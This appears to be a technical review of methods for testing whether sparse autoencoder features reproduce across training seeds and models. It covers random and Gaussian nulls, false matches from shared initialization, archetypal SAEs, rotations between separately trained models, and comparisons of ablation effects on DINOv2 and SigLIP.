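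Random directions are the null that takes the least compute. For the version that matches the covariance, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) estimates the covariance from 100,000 tokens, draws vectors from a normal distribution with that covariance, and scales them to length one. On layers with one dominant component, this null is too strict for the reason given above, so it makes sense to first remove that component from both the real and the random directions.

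A list of random directions has no activations, so it can't serve as a null baseline for measures based on when features fire. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) generates activations by giving a random dictionary a single firing threshold, set so that about as many features are active per token as in the real SAE. The averages were close, at 122.6 and 127.8, but this did not match the distributions. The median token activated only 50 random features, and 11% of the random features never fired on the tokens used to set the threshold.

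An SAE with a frozen decoder needs no hand-set thresholds because its encoder is trained as usual. Li built five for each setting, with decoder directions fixed at their random starting values. Partly frozen SAEs can score surprisingly close to fully trained ones. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B with a frozen decoder, a frozen encoder, or a "soft-frozen" decoder, in which each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting value. Averaged over SAE designs, these baselines scored 0.87 for how well automatic explanations predict when features fire, against 0.90 for fully trained SAEs. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 when a single feature had to identify a concept, and 0.73 against 0.72 on targeted edits of the model.

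Those benchmark scores are little evidence of whether features recur across seeds, because two SAEs with independently frozen random decoders have exactly the decoder similarity of random dictionaries, however well they score. The soft-frozen version is not a proper null for matching because its decoder directions can move closer together during training. A cosine limit of 0.8 allows each direction to turn by up to 37 degrees, so two that start 81 degrees apart could end only 7 degrees apart. Korznikov and colleagues also start their baselines and their trained SAEs from the same random values. This makes the comparison of benchmark scores fair, but a matching test needs a frozen SAE with its own seed, as in Li's design.

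The Gaussian null tests whether the layer's covariance is enough for an SAE to find the same directions. Li drew as many artificial tokens as there were real ones from a Gaussian with mean zero and that covariance, then trained SAEs on them with the same recipe. Gaussian data have no rare, distinct causes for a feature to pick out, so agreement with these SAEs can come only from the covariance and the procedure.

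Both kinds of control SAE also differ from trained SAEs in how many features are active and how much variance they explain. On SigLIP, the trained SAEs had 223 active features per token, the Gaussian ones 819 and the frozen ones 929. The share of variance left unexplained was 9.6%, 10.6% and 14.0%, respectively. A control may fail a firing or ablation test simply because it has about four times as many active features. Almost no control pair passed Li's ablation comparison, which is reassuring but does not isolate the effect of learned directions.

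The choice of what to match with the control also matters. Li matched trained features to features in control SAEs, which shows how closely a trained feature can be matched when the control has learned no counterpart. Matching two control SAEs with each other shows how much agreement the training procedure produces by itself. To claim that features recur because the model contains them, one needs both comparisons.

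Permuted matches keep the trained SAEs and change only which features are paired. Three times, Li gave each of 128 sampled features the match of another sampled feature. This preserves how densely and how often the features fire, so it is a good null for comparing codes or effects. It is too lenient for decoder cosines, because a permuted match is an arbitrary pair, while a real match is the best of thousands of candidates. In 768 dimensions, an arbitrary pair would typically have a cosine of about 0.04, while the best chance match reaches 0.14.

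### Reconstruction settles before the features do

Comparisons with a null show that an SAE's reconstruction can converge long before its directions agree with those of another run. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility*, an ICML 2026 workshop paper, computes a separate random-dictionary null for each similarity measure. In runs with limited compute on a stored set of activations, reconstruction appeared to have converged while decoder similarity was within 1.5% of the null (below 0.146, for example, if the null were 0.143). Longer training raised decoder similarity, but agreement in firing and in function lagged behind. The same abstract also appears as *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders*, so the two entries are one study.

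Liu, in *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, followed the process in a small transformer trained on arithmetic modulo 113, with activations of 128 dimensions. Liu's null rests on the same argument as the derivation above, carried out more exactly, and came within 0.03% of the similarity between simulated random dictionaries. Reconstruction stopped improving by epoch 20, where an epoch is one pass through the training data. The mean maximum cosine of TopK SAEs kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs and levelled off at 0.73, or 2.44 times the null. (Liu also found a brief early spike, produced by resetting features that had stopped firing, which was not a sign of learned structure.)

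On layer 21 of Pythia-410M, which has 1,024 dimensions, sufficiently trained SAEs of every size reached 4.3 to 4.7 times the similarity expected by chance. Their sizes ranged from 1.3 to 10 times the effective rank, a measure of how many dimensions are in use. Stability had seemed to depend on this ratio when the SAEs were undertrained.

Agreement was lower on Pythia-410M than on the arithmetic model, even though its score was a larger multiple of the null. Pythia's effective rank cannot exceed 1,024, so its largest dictionary had at most 10,240 features, for which the null is about 0.12. Even 4.7 times that is below 0.6, compared with 0.73 on the arithmetic model, whose null was about 0.30. Because the score cannot exceed 1, the multiple cannot exceed one divided by the null, which is about 3.3 for the arithmetic model and above 8 for Pythia. A paper that reports a multiple should therefore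 also give the raw score and the null.

Ghosh and colleagues found a similar gap on a larger language model, though they did not compute a null. They trained SAEs on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens and compared each with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. On Gemma-2-2B, reconstructions from the SAEs trained on less data preserved the model's predictions nearly as well as the reference's did. But just 2% of features had a strict match in the reference at 5 million tokens, rising to 29% at 50 million. Chance matches are not a concern at a strict threshold in a model this wide, so the rise reflects real convergence towards the reference.

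Tests on artificial data show that good reconstruction is weak evidence that an SAE has found the true features. Korznikov and colleagues built 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 known directions, some common and some very rare, and trained SAEs of four designs with one latent per direction. All four explained 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the true directions and the other three only 7% to 9%, almost all of them common ones.

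### Trained and random GPT-2

Gerasimov and colleagues used the random-model null to test whether text and SAE training alone could produce stable features. They repeated their procedure on a GPT-2 with random weights, keeping the architecture and SAE settings the same. They call this a dead-salmon baseline, after a brain-imaging study in which uncorrected statistics appeared to show activity in a dead salmon.

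The SAEs of the trained GPT-2 kept a large group of stable features over a wide range of cosine thresholds. On the random GPT-2, the stable share fell sharply and most features were unstable. All runs on a given model used the same order of activations, so a shared data order alone is not enough to create stable features. However, the random network differs from the trained one in how its activations are distributed, as well as in lacking learned concepts. Running Li's Gaussian null on the same layer would help separate the effects of these two differences.

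Automatic explanations did not reveal the difference between the trained and random models. In this test, one language model describes a feature from examples, and an evaluator uses the description to predict which other passages activate the feature. Many features of the random GPT-2 scored highly. This is plausible because an untrained transformer still receives a different input vector for each token, and a feature that responds to one word is easy to describe. Convincing descriptions of both features in a match are therefore poor evidence that the model learned them.

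### Why pairs of SAEs are not independent samples

Comparing every SAE with every other one produces many scores from few training runs. Paulo and Belrose's nine SAEs give 36 pairs, but each SAE appears in eight of them, so if one trains badly, all eight of its scores fall.

A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose each pair's score is a common mean plus one contribution from each of its two SAEs, and the contributions vary independently with variance σ². The average over all pairs among n SAEs then has variance 4σ²/n, so its precision depends on the number of SAEs, not the number of pairs. For nine SAEs, the variance is 0.44σ². Someone who treated the 36 scores as independent would estimate it as 0.044σ² on average and draw error bars about a third as wide as they should be. With three SAEs, as in each *PhysSAE* average, the error bars would be half as wide as they should be.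 Real scores also vary for reasons specific to each pair, which makes the understatement smaller.

One remedy is to resample whole SAEs and recompute the average each time, so that all the scores involving an SAE are included or left out together. Delisle and Tan did this in a ten-seed experiment on GPT-2, also resampling the evaluation texts, and their main result held. Another remedy is to use only pairs that share no SAE, but nine SAEs yield only four such pairs.

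Gerasimov and colleagues estimate a feature's reappearance probability by comparing the SAE that contains it with 95 others, whose initial weights are independent of each other. Given that feature and the common data order, the 95 outcomes are independent, so an estimate of 0.75 has a standard error of about 0.04. The average over all features still depends on the starting SAE, so they repeated the calculation with five starting SAEs.

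Li's 2,560 pairs per setting come from 640 features, each matched into four other SAEs. A feature that is hard to match will tend to fail in all four, so Li resampled features and kept each one's four pairs together. The five trained SAEs stayed fixed, so the resulting intervals describe how the results vary with the choice of features, but not how much they would change with five new seeds.

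## False matches from shared initialization and training procedure

The chance levels above are for two SAEs that start training from independent random directions. If both start from the same directions, every feature has a perfect match before training, and some of that similarity can remain afterward. Certain training procedures can also create agreement between SAEs that started from different directions. Comparing the score with that of random dictionaries doesn't reveal either problem, because both raise the score well above chance, as real matches would.

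### When two runs start from the same directions

Suppose a feature's decoder direction starts at (1, 0, 0) in both runs. Training moves it to (0.96, 0.28, 0) in the first run and to (0.96, 0, 0.28) in the second. Each direction has turned by only 16 degrees, and the two turned at right angles to each other, so the runs learned nothing in common. Their decoder cosine is still 0.96 × 0.96 ≈ 0.92, which would count as an excellent match.

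More generally, let c₁ and c₂ be the cosines of the two trained directions with their shared start, and let m be the cosine between the directions in which they moved away from it. Then

decoder cosine = c₁c₂ + m √(1 − c₁²) √(1 − c₂²)

In a wide layer, m is close to zero for unrelated movements, so the pair's cosine similarity is about c₁c₂. The pair then passes the usual threshold of 0.7 if both directions stay within about 33 degrees of their shared start. The start's contribution shrinks quickly as they move further, and is only 0.09 if both end with a cosine of 0.3 to it.

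Features that rarely fire are the most likely to keep their initial directions. A feature that never fires adds nothing to the reconstruction, so the reconstruction error provides no gradient to change its direction. Some training recipes add a separate loss to revive such features. Without such a loss, if two runs share an initialization and 10% of the features never fire in either run, all of those features match at a cosine similarity of 1, although neither SAE uses them.

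Shared initialization can also raise the overlap when the directions move far from their initial values during training, because two runs that start at the same point are more likely to reach the same local optimum. The features they share may describe the activations well, but the overlap then overstates how often a run from a different starting point would find them.

Giving each SAE its own initial weights prevents false matches from shared initialization. If those weights are saved, running the matching code on the untrained SAEs shows whether the initializations were independent. With 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, the mean maximum cosine similarity is about 0.14 for independent initializations and 1 for identical ones.

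If a shared start was unavoidable, each direction's cosine with its own start gives c₁ and c₂, and the equation can be solved for m. In the worked case, a decoder cosine of 0.92 gives m = 0. If both directions had ended with a cosine of only 0.1 to their start, the same 0.92 would give m = 0.92, meaning the two runs had moved in similar directions. This check detects directions that hardly moved, but not runs that moved from the same start to the same local optimum. Detecting those requires training with different initial weights.

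If the initial weights weren't saved, feature indices can help determine whether two runs shared an initialization. Independent runs list their features in unrelated orders, so a one-to-one matching should pair only about one feature with the same index in the other run by chance, regardless of dictionary size. Hundreds of same-index matches would suggest a shared initialization.

### The Gemma Scope SAEs

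*Mechanistic Permutability* (Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov, 2025) follows features from one layer of Gemma 2 2B to the next, using SAEs from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of SAEs trained on its Gemma 2 language models. The paper's method, SAE Match, pairs features one-to-one to minimize the squared difference between the two SAEs' weights. These are JumpReLU SAEs, so each feature has a firing threshold. Before matching, the method multiplies each feature's decoder direction by that threshold and divides its encoder row and bias by the same value. This leaves the SAE's output unchanged but makes the decoder vectors reflect the growing size of the activations in later layers.

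To check the matches, Balagansky and colleagues had a language model compare published descriptions of the paired features. Pairs with similar weights tended to have similar descriptions. From the tenth layer on, features stayed recognizably similar for about five layers. In another test, they computed the codes at one layer, reordered them according to the matching and decoded them with the next layer's SAE, which skips a layer of the model. Beyond the tenth layer, this made the model only slightly worse at predicting text.

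Paulo and Belrose report that DeepMind's interpretability team told them, in personal communication, that every SAE in the collection had the same initialization seed. They conclude that the positive results are "likely dependent on this hyperparameter choice". Balagansky and colleagues don't discuss seeds, and Paulo and Belrose did not retrain the SAEs to test this.

Two of Balagansky and colleagues' results suggest that directions staying near their shared start are not the main explanation. When they paired features by index instead of matching them, the error was high for all the SAE weights. It would have been low if most directions had stayed near their start, although an average error could hide a minority that did. The early layers also shared a seed, but the language model judged almost no pairs there to have the same meaning. They attribute this to the uneven sparsity of those layers'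 SAEs, which average between 59 and 141 active features per token.

The second route, in which a shared start leads to the same local optimum, is harder to rule out. Neighbouring layers of the residual stream have similar activations, so two SAEs that start alike might settle on the same features even when other sets would have worked equally well. The matches would be genuine, but the match rate would depend on the seed. This does little harm when tracing a given set of features through the model, and may even help, but it matters if the match rate is taken as evidence that the features belong to the model. Retraining one layer's SAE from a new seed and repeating the matching would measure the effect. Balagansky and colleagues also applied their method to Llama-3.1-8B, but we can't use those results to settle the question without knowing how the SAEs were seeded.

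### Archetypal SAEs

Fel, Lubana and colleagues proposed archetypal SAEs in 2025 as a cure for unstable dictionaries. An ordinary SAE can point its decoder vectors anywhere. An archetypal SAE has to build each one from real data, as a weighted average of representative activations, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1. The representatives are usually centroids from k-means, a standard algorithm that sorts the activations into clusters and takes the mean of each cluster. The relaxed version also allows a small correction. If the rows of C are the centroids and the rows of W are the weights, the decoder is

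D = WC + Λ

where no row of the correction Λ may be longer than a fixed bound δ. Fel and colleagues reported that separately trained archetypal SAEs agreed better at the end of training than ordinary ones, and they credited the constraint.

Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, object that the decoders in these runs start out identical. The runs share one set of centroids, C, and W starts as the identity matrix, so every decoder D begins equal to C. The encoder weights and the order of the data vary between runs, but the stability score compares only decoders. Brzozowski and Chung therefore distinguish stability, meaning agreement at the end of training, from stabilization, in which runs from different starting points move closer together. Only stabilization shows that the data lead the runs towards a common solution.

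To look for stabilization, they tracked pairs of TopK SAEs through 50 million tokens of training on layer 6 of Pythia 160M. Each SAE had 4,096 features and K = 20. They measured distance as one minus the mean maximum cosine similarity.

- Ordinary SAEs with random starts steadily converged and ended about 0.17 apart.
- Archetypal SAEs with the shared k-means start stayed at a distance of zero throughout.
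- Archetypal SAEs with random W and Λ started 0.88 apart, about what chance would give, and ended about 0.35 apart.

The constrained SAEs converged from different starts, but more slowly than ordinary ones. Brzozowski and Chung call this result decisive, which seems too strong. A random mixture of centroids may be a poor starting point, so the constraint may not fully explain the slower convergence. They also acknowledge that longer training could change the order.

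A second experiment more clearly separates the effect of the starting point from that of the constraint. Here, the distance between two dictionaries is one minus their mean cosine similarity under Hungarian matching.

| SAE | Distance, DINOv2 | Explained variance, DINOv2 | Distance, Pythia 160M | Explained variance, Pythia 160M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, random start | 0.433 | 0.573 | 0.200 | 0.937 |
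| Archetypal, k-means start | 0.243 | 0.542 | 0.170 | 0.758 |
| Ordinary, k-means start | 0.068 | 0.570 | 0.112 | 0.914 |

An ordinary SAE with the k-means start beats the archetypal SAE on both measures, so the shared start can account for all of the archetypal SAE's advantage over random starts. Adding the constraint made the dictionaries less similar and the reconstructions worse, especially on Pythia. Brzozowski and Chung also switched off the constraint inside the archetypal SAE and got exactly the numbers in the last row. They point out that the two setups perform the same computation, so this result checks the code but provides no further evidence.

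The low distances in the last row are not evidence of convergence either. Brzozowski and Chung suggest that centroids lie in dense regions of the data, so the directions need to move less during training. The cosine between each direction and its starting centroid would show how much of the agreement comes from the initialization, but they don't report it.

The experiments are small. The DINOv2 test used pictures from a single class, rabbits, and the Pythia test used one layer. Both took their settings from Fel and colleagues' public example without tuning them. Archetypal SAEs with a shared start also stayed at zero distance in the first experiment but ended 0.170 apart in the second, on the same layer. The two experiments used different text, training lengths and distance measures, any of which might explain the discrepancy.

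Brzozowski and Chung also criticize computing cosines without first centring the activations. Cosines measure angles from the origin, so if all activations share a large mean, their centroids point in similar directions whatever they represent. The average cosine between two centroids was 0.36 on Pythia and 0.30 on DINOv2. Subtracting the mean activation first brought both averages to about zero. Fel and colleagues' paper describes standardizing the activations, which would remove the mean, but Brzozowski and Chung found no such step in the public notebook or code library. This casts doubt on the notebook's stability scores, though it does not show how Fel and colleagues computed the published ones. The numbers in the table come from centred activations, so the finding about initialization doesn't depend on this criticism.

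A shared mean can also distort other comparisons, because it makes uniformly random directions too lenient a null. Permuting the matches would reveal this, since arbitrary pairs would score around 0.3 instead of zero.

Starting every run from the same centroids makes a retrained SAE's dictionary easier to align with the old one, which helps people reuse labels. But the resulting agreement can't be used as evidence that the model contains those features.

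### Resets and warm starts

SAEs with independent initial weights can still appear to match because of how they were trained. Many recipes periodically reset features that have stopped firing, and Liu found that this can briefly make two SAEs look far more alike than they are. On the transformer trained on arithmetic modulo 113, the mean maximum cosine jumped to 0.888 at epoch 10 and then fell below that of an unregularized baseline. The peak was about three times the null and well above the 0.73 that TopK SAEs reached after long training.

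This spike may come from how resets choose new directions. In the recipe of Bricken and colleagues, a reset points a dead feature at an input that the SAE reconstructs badly. Two SAEs trained on the same data may reconstruct the same inputs badly and so receive similar new directions, which later training then makes less similar. The small arithmetic task would make this more likely, since it has only 113 × 113 = 12,769 pairs of numbers to choose from. Plotting the similarity over the whole of training reveals a spike that a single measurement would miss, and runs without resets show whether the resets caused it.

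Researchers sometimes give SAEs a shared starting point on purpose. To track how features change during fine-tuning (further training on a narrower task), they may train an SAE at each checkpoint, starting from the weights of the previous checkpoint's SAE. This warm start lets features keep their index, but a feature may then change because the model changed or only because the SAE received more training.

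*Null-step control for SAE feature drift*, a data release for an anonymous paper, includes a control for the effect of retraining. The researchers retrained the first SAE with the same recipe on activations from the unchanged model, so any movement had to come from the retraining. For JumpReLU SAEs at layer 18, the release gives a share of 95.1%, or 91.3% after a correction for frozen features, which appears to be the portion of the measured drift that retraining alone reproduces. The replications vary the SAE's seed but not the fine-tuning run, so the figure may not hold for other fine-tuning runs. The control is easy to adopt. It addresses the error of mistaking the effects of extra training for a change in the model, which is the opposite of the error in the worked case, where a shared start makes unrelated features look alike.

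### SAEs from separately trained models

When the models themselves come from different seeds, their SAEs have no common coordinate system, so high decoder cosines between them need an explanation. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, measured the mean maximum cosine between SAEs of different models in two settings. It was 0.89 in the later layers of a two-layer transformer with about 104,000 parameters, trained to track nested brackets, and between 0.91 and 0.93 in the intermediate layers of nine public versions of Pythia-70M that differ in their training seed.

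Yet an SAE from one model reconstructed another model's activations poorly. In the small transformer, its explained variance was negative at every internal point McCann tested, so it did worse than always predicting the mean activation. In Pythia, its explained variance ranged from −2.11 to 0.75 and was negative from the third layer on.

McCann fixed the failure by rotating the second model's activations to align with the first's. McCann ran both models on the same text and collected their activations in two matrices, A₀ and A₁, with one row per token, then found the orthogonal matrix R (a rotation, possibly with a reflection) that makes A₁R as close as possible to A₀. This is an orthogonal Procrustes fit. The first model's SAE then explained 97.6% to 99.0% of the variance in the rotated activations for the small transformer and 85% to 99% for Pythia.

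The rotations also looked random. The squared distance between R and the identity matrix is 2d − 2 tr(R), where d is the number of dimensions and tr(R) is the sum of R's diagonal entries. For a random rotation, tr(R) is close to zero, so the distance should be about √(2 × 512) = 32 in Pythia's 512 dimensions. The measured average was 31.99.

A random rotation is hard to reconcile with the high decoder cosines. If a feature points along d in one model and the other model's coordinates are randomly rotated, its counterpart should have a cosine with d of only about 1/√512 = 0.04. Searching a dictionary of 4,096 features for the best chance match raises the expected score to at most about 0.18. For the small transformer, with 512 features in 64 dimensions, it is at most about 0.44. McCann's scores are far above both. He suggests that the decoders align while the encoders read from a rotated frame.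 But an SAE's decoder must reconstruct the same activation that its encoder reads, so rotating the activations should rotate both.

A shared SAE initialization would explain why the decoders matched but transfer failed. In the worked case, two directions that stayed within 16 degrees of a common start had a cosine of 0.92, almost exactly the Pythia figure. The decoders could have stayed similarly close to their shared start while the encoders adapted to each model's own activations. Such SAEs could still reconstruct well, as Li's SAEs with frozen random decoders did.

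This is a conjecture, because McCann does not state whether the SAEs shared their initial weights and reports no null for the decoder cosines. Counting same-index matches in the saved SAEs would be a quick test, but training new SAEs from separate seeds would be a better one. If a random rotation separates the models, the new SAEs' decoder cosines should be near chance at first and rise after the rotation is applied to one of the dictionaries.

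McCann ran a null test for reconstruction, and the result weakens the case that the rotation recovers individual features. In the small transformer, the SAE explained 94% to 98% of the variance of Gaussian noise with the same mean and covariance as the activations. It explained only slightly more of the variance of the rotated activations, so most of the recovery could come from aligning the covariances.

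Comparing the codes is a more direct test. McCann ran one SAE on the activations of two Pythia models for the same text and correlated each feature's codes between the models. Depending on the layer, the mean correlation was 0.01 to 0.08 without the rotation and 0.25 to 0.44 with it. After rotation, 15% to 51% of features had a correlation above 0.5. The rotation helps, but many features still fire on different tokens in the two models. The title of McCann's post, *Features of SAEs are universal* (2026), is qualified by "but only up to an unknown random rotation". Even with that qualifier, it claims more than these correlations support. McCann asks readers to scrutinize the claim of randomness especially.

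McCann also describes decoder cosine as the standard evidence that separately trained models share features, citing Bricken and colleagues among others. But Bricken and colleagues compared codes, which does not require the models to share coordinates.

The same difficulty can arise within a single training run. On layer 3 of one Pythia-70M model, McCann tried to transfer an SAE between the checkpoints at steps 3,000 and 143,000. Explained variance was −0.86 without a rotation and 0.73 with one, compared with 0.91 for an SAE evaluated on the checkpoint it was trained on. The result covers only one layer and one pair of checkpoints, and McCann calls it the most dubious part of the work.

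Steering vectors, which are added to a model's activations to change its behaviour, also transferred badly. Three vectors from one Pythia-70M model changed the outputs of models trained from other seeds 1.8 to 10 times as much as they changed the original model's outputs. McCann recommends rotating steering vectors before reusing them, but lists the expected improvement as an untested prediction.

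## Comparing the effects of removing matched features

Two matched features may still do different things even after chance and a shared starting point have been ruled out. *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* (2026), which follows features from layer to layer, notes that a high decoder cosine means two features write in similar directions but doesn't show that they are active on the same tokens. The most direct check is to ablate a feature, separately ablate its match, and compare the effects on the model's output.

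### Recording an ablation fingerprint

An ablation fingerprint is the set of changes in a model's output, over a fixed set of inputs, that ablating one feature causes. Comparing a feature with its match takes five steps:

1. Choose inputs that neither SAE trained on and that played no part in the matching.
2. Run the unedited model on them and store its output.
3. Subtract the first feature's contribution from every token at the SAE's layer, run the later layers, and subtract the stored output from the new one. The differences form the first fingerprint.
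4. Return to the unedited activations and repeat step 3 with the match, using the codes that the second SAE computes.
5. Compare the two fingerprints.

Write h for the activations of one input, a for the feature's contributions to them and g for the later layers. The fingerprint's entry for that input is

δ = g(h − a) − g(h)

The fingerprint depends on g as well as on the contribution, because later layers may amplify a small contribution or ignore a large one.

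DINOv2 returns 257 vectors of 768 entries for each image, so a fingerprint over 500 images has about 99 million entries. To compare two fingerprints, researchers need a score that reduces the comparison to one number.

### Cosine and output error

One option is the cosine between the two fingerprints, each treated as a single long vector. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, define this as the causal similarity of two features. Li instead uses the output error, which is the squared distance between the fingerprints divided by the squared size of the first:

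ε = Σ‖δ′ − δ‖² / Σ‖δ‖²

Here δ belongs to the first feature and δ′ to its match, and the sums run over the inputs. Suppose the output has two entries, there is one input, and ablating the first feature changes the output by (4, 0):

| Effect of ablating the match | Cosine | Output error |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| (2, 0) | 1 | 0.25 |
| (8, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 0) | undefined | 1 |
| (0, 4) | 0 | 2 |
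| (−4, 0) | −1 | 4 |

The cosine ignores size, so a match can score perfectly even if removing it has half or twice the effect of removing the first feature. That difference would matter to someone who wants the same edit from a retrained SAE. The output error accounts for size, but it is 1 both when the match's effect is twice as large as it should be and when the match has no effect. Reporting the cosine and the ratio of sizes alongside the error distinguishes these cases.

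The three quantities are linked. If r is the size of the match's effect divided by the size of the first effect, and s is the cosine, then

ε = 1 + r² − 2rs

For a given cosine s, the error is smallest when the size ratio r equals s, where the error is 1 − s². An error of at most 0.25 therefore requires a cosine of at least √0.75, or about 0.87, and a size ratio between 0.5 and 1.5. Meeting both conditions isn't always enough, because an effect with a cosine of 0.87 passes only if its size ratio is close to 0.87.

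Unlike the cosine, the output error depends on which feature comes first. With a first effect of (4, 0) and a match of (2, 0), the error is 0.25. If we swap them, the squared distance is still 4, but the squared size of the first effect falls from 16 to 4, so the error rises to 1. A claim that two features are interchangeable should therefore be based on the error in both directions.

### Which output to compare

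A fingerprint can cover everything the model returns or only the part that someone will use. Li's main test compares every token that the vision encoder returns after its last layer. A program that classifies or retrieves images often reads only one summary vector per image, so Li repeated the test on that vector. On 500 images that no earlier step had used, the number of passing pairs hardly changed:

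| Output | DINOv2 layer 6 | SigLIP layer 11 | DINOv2 layer 11, half-width SAEs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tokens | 316 of 2,560 | 1,045 of 2,560 | 1,783 of 2,560 |
| One vector per image | 326 of 2,560 | 1,094 of 2,560 | 1,770 of 2,560 |
| Pairs whose result differed | 30 | 55 | 81 |

The totals don't show which pairs passed on one output and failed on the other, but these make up at most 3% of the pairs in any setting. For these encoders, the choice of output has little effect on the overall pass rate, though it can change the result for a particular feature.

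For a language model, the natural outputs to compare are the logits, the scores from which the model computes the probability of each possible next token. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the average change across the vocabulary should be subtracted from each fingerprint before comparison. Otherwise, two ablations could look alike because of a shift that doesn't affect predictions. Weighting all tokens equally can also mislead, as with Bricken and colleagues' "pone" features, whose effects disagreed mainly on tokens that were implausible anyway. Comparing changes in probability instead gives such tokens little weight.

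A single number, such as the rise in the model's prediction error, is too coarse to identify a feature by the effect of ablating it. Ablating one feature might make a model worse at closing brackets and ablating another might make it worse at spelling names, yet both could raise the error by the same amount.

### Features whose removal changes almost nothing

The output error is unreliable when the first effect is close to zero, because it divides one tiny number by another and rounding can determine the result. If neither feature has any effect, the error is zero divided by zero. Counting such a pair as a pass would treat the lack of any effect as evidence of a match.

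Many SAE features may have very small effects. *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages* (2024), which trained SAEs on models of artificial grammars, reports that most of the SAEs' features had no causal effect on the models' computation. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) examined 2,872 features of the Llama Scope SAEs whose decoder directions point towards the embedding of a single token. All fired on that token at least once in 4,096 passages. Ablation changed the token's logit by more than 0.1 for 69.7% of them. For the rest, it changed the token's odds by about a tenth at most. These remaining features might have larger effects on other tokens, which a full fingerprint would include.

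A study should therefore set a minimum effect before looking at the results, and report how many features fall below it. The minimum should apply only to the first feature in each pair. If the first feature has a clear effect and its match has none, the study should count the pair as a failure, with an error of 1.

Li required each feature to fire on at least 8 images in each of two sets of 500, and its effect to be at least 0.01% of the size of the unedited output. Every sampled feature met both requirements. The smallest effect in any of the three settings was about 0.13% of the output's size, so the effect threshold did not inflate the pass rates. In a language model with many inert features, the same threshold could exclude a large share of the dictionary, and the pass rate would then describe only the remaining features.

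### How often matched features pass

Li's November 2026 preprint reports the fullest test of this kind. In each of three settings, Li trained five ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty, using different seeds, on layers of DINOv2 and SigLIP, which have twelve layers each. Li sampled 128 features from each SAE and matched them to features in the other four by Hungarian matching on decoder directions, giving 640 features and 2,560 pairs per setting. Li trained the SAEs on 4,000 COCO photographs of everyday scenes and computed the fingerprints from 500 other photographs. A pair passed if its output error was at most 0.25. Li developed the test on a fourth setting, DINOv2 layer 11 with 6,144 features, and fixed this bound before measuring the other three.

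| | DINOv2 layer 6 | SigLIP layer 11 | DINOv2 layer 11, half width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features per SAE | 6,144 | 6,144 | 3,072 |
| Active features per token | 552 | 223 | 76 |
| Pairs that passed, of 2,560 | 304 | 1,057 | 1,790 |
| Share with error at most 0.1 | 7.5% | 33.7% | 61.1% |
| Share with error at most 0.25 | 11.9% | 41.3% | 69.9% |
| Share with error at most 0.5 | 16.3% | 46.3% | 74.9% |

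The settings rank in the same order at every bound. Raising the bound from 0.1 to 0.5 adds only 9 to 14 percentage points to the share of pairs that pass, so most pairs either agree closely or disagree badly. The choice of bound matters most at DINOv2 layer 6, where this increase more than doubles the number of pairs that pass.

Each of the other settings differs from the development setting in only one way, which helps explain the range of pass rates. In the development setting, 40.5% of pairs passed. Replacing DINOv2 with SigLIP hardly changed this figure. Moving from layer 11 to layer 6 cut it to 11.9%, and halving the number of features raised it to 69.9%. The effect of dictionary size is consistent with Paulo and Belrose's finding that smaller dictionaries overlap more across seeds.

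The effect of depth is harder to interpret. An edit at layer 11 passes through only one more layer and a final normalization, so two similar contributions have little opportunity to produce different effects. An edit at layer 6 passes through six more layers. But the layer 6 SAEs also had far more active features per token and fewer close matches, and either difference could lower the pass rate.

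Many of the pairs that failed already had dissimilar weights. Li calls a match strong if its decoder and encoder cosines both exceed 0.7, a rule similar to Paulo and Belrose's. Only 512 of the 2,560 pairs at DINOv2 layer 6 were strong, compared with 1,338 at SigLIP layer 11 and 2,016 in the half-width setting. Of these strong matches, 59%, 79% and 89% passed, respectively. If two features count as the same only when ablating them has the same effect, a study that treated every strong match as the same feature would be wrong about two in five of them at DINOv2 layer 6.

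Whether a match passes depends largely on the feature and much less on the particular pair of SAEs. At DINOv2 layer 6, 50 of the 640 sampled features passed with their matches in all four other SAEs, compared with 211 and 368 of 640 in the other two settings. If each pair had passed independently at the average rate, we would expect fewer than 1, about 19 and about 153. These features account for two thirds of the passing pairs at layer 6 and about four fifths in the other two settings. Most of the sampled features at layer 6 did not pass with any of the other SAEs.

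The counts were also stable when Li changed the images or the features. Fresh images gave 316, 1,045 and 1,783 passes, and a second sample of 128 features from each SAE gave 298, 994 and 1,812. At DINOv2 layer 6, the number of passes ranged from 55 to 76 out of 512 depending on which SAE supplied the first feature. The result did not depend on any single SAE, although five SAEs are too few to show how much the rate varies across seeds.

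### Do unrelated features pass too?

Passing the test would mean little if ablating any two features changed the output in roughly the same way. Li therefore ran the test on pairs that should fail, using the frozen-decoder, Gaussian and permuted controls. Li also ran it on two altered copies of each SAE, for which the correct result was known.

| Pairs that passed | DINOv2 layer 6 | SigLIP layer 11 | DINOv2 layer 11, half width |
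|---|---|---|---|
| Match in an SAE with a frozen random decoder | 0 of 3,200 | 0 of 3,200 | 0 of 3,200 |
| Match in an SAE trained on Gaussian data | not trained | 0 of 2,560 | 1 of 2,560 |
| Permuted matches | 0 of 1,536 | 0 of 1,536 | 0 of 1,536 |
| Real matches of the same features | 54 of 512 | 230 of 512 | 356 of 512 |
| Reordered and rescaled copy | 640 of 640 | 640 of 640 | 640 of 640 |
| Copy with exchanged encoders | 0 of 640 | 0 of 640 | 0 of 640 |

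Li planned the frozen-decoder and Gaussian controls in advance and required real matches to beat them by at least 10 percentage points. All three settings met this requirement, but DINOv2 layer 6 met it only narrowly, with a pass rate of 11.9% and an interval whose lower end was 9.6%.

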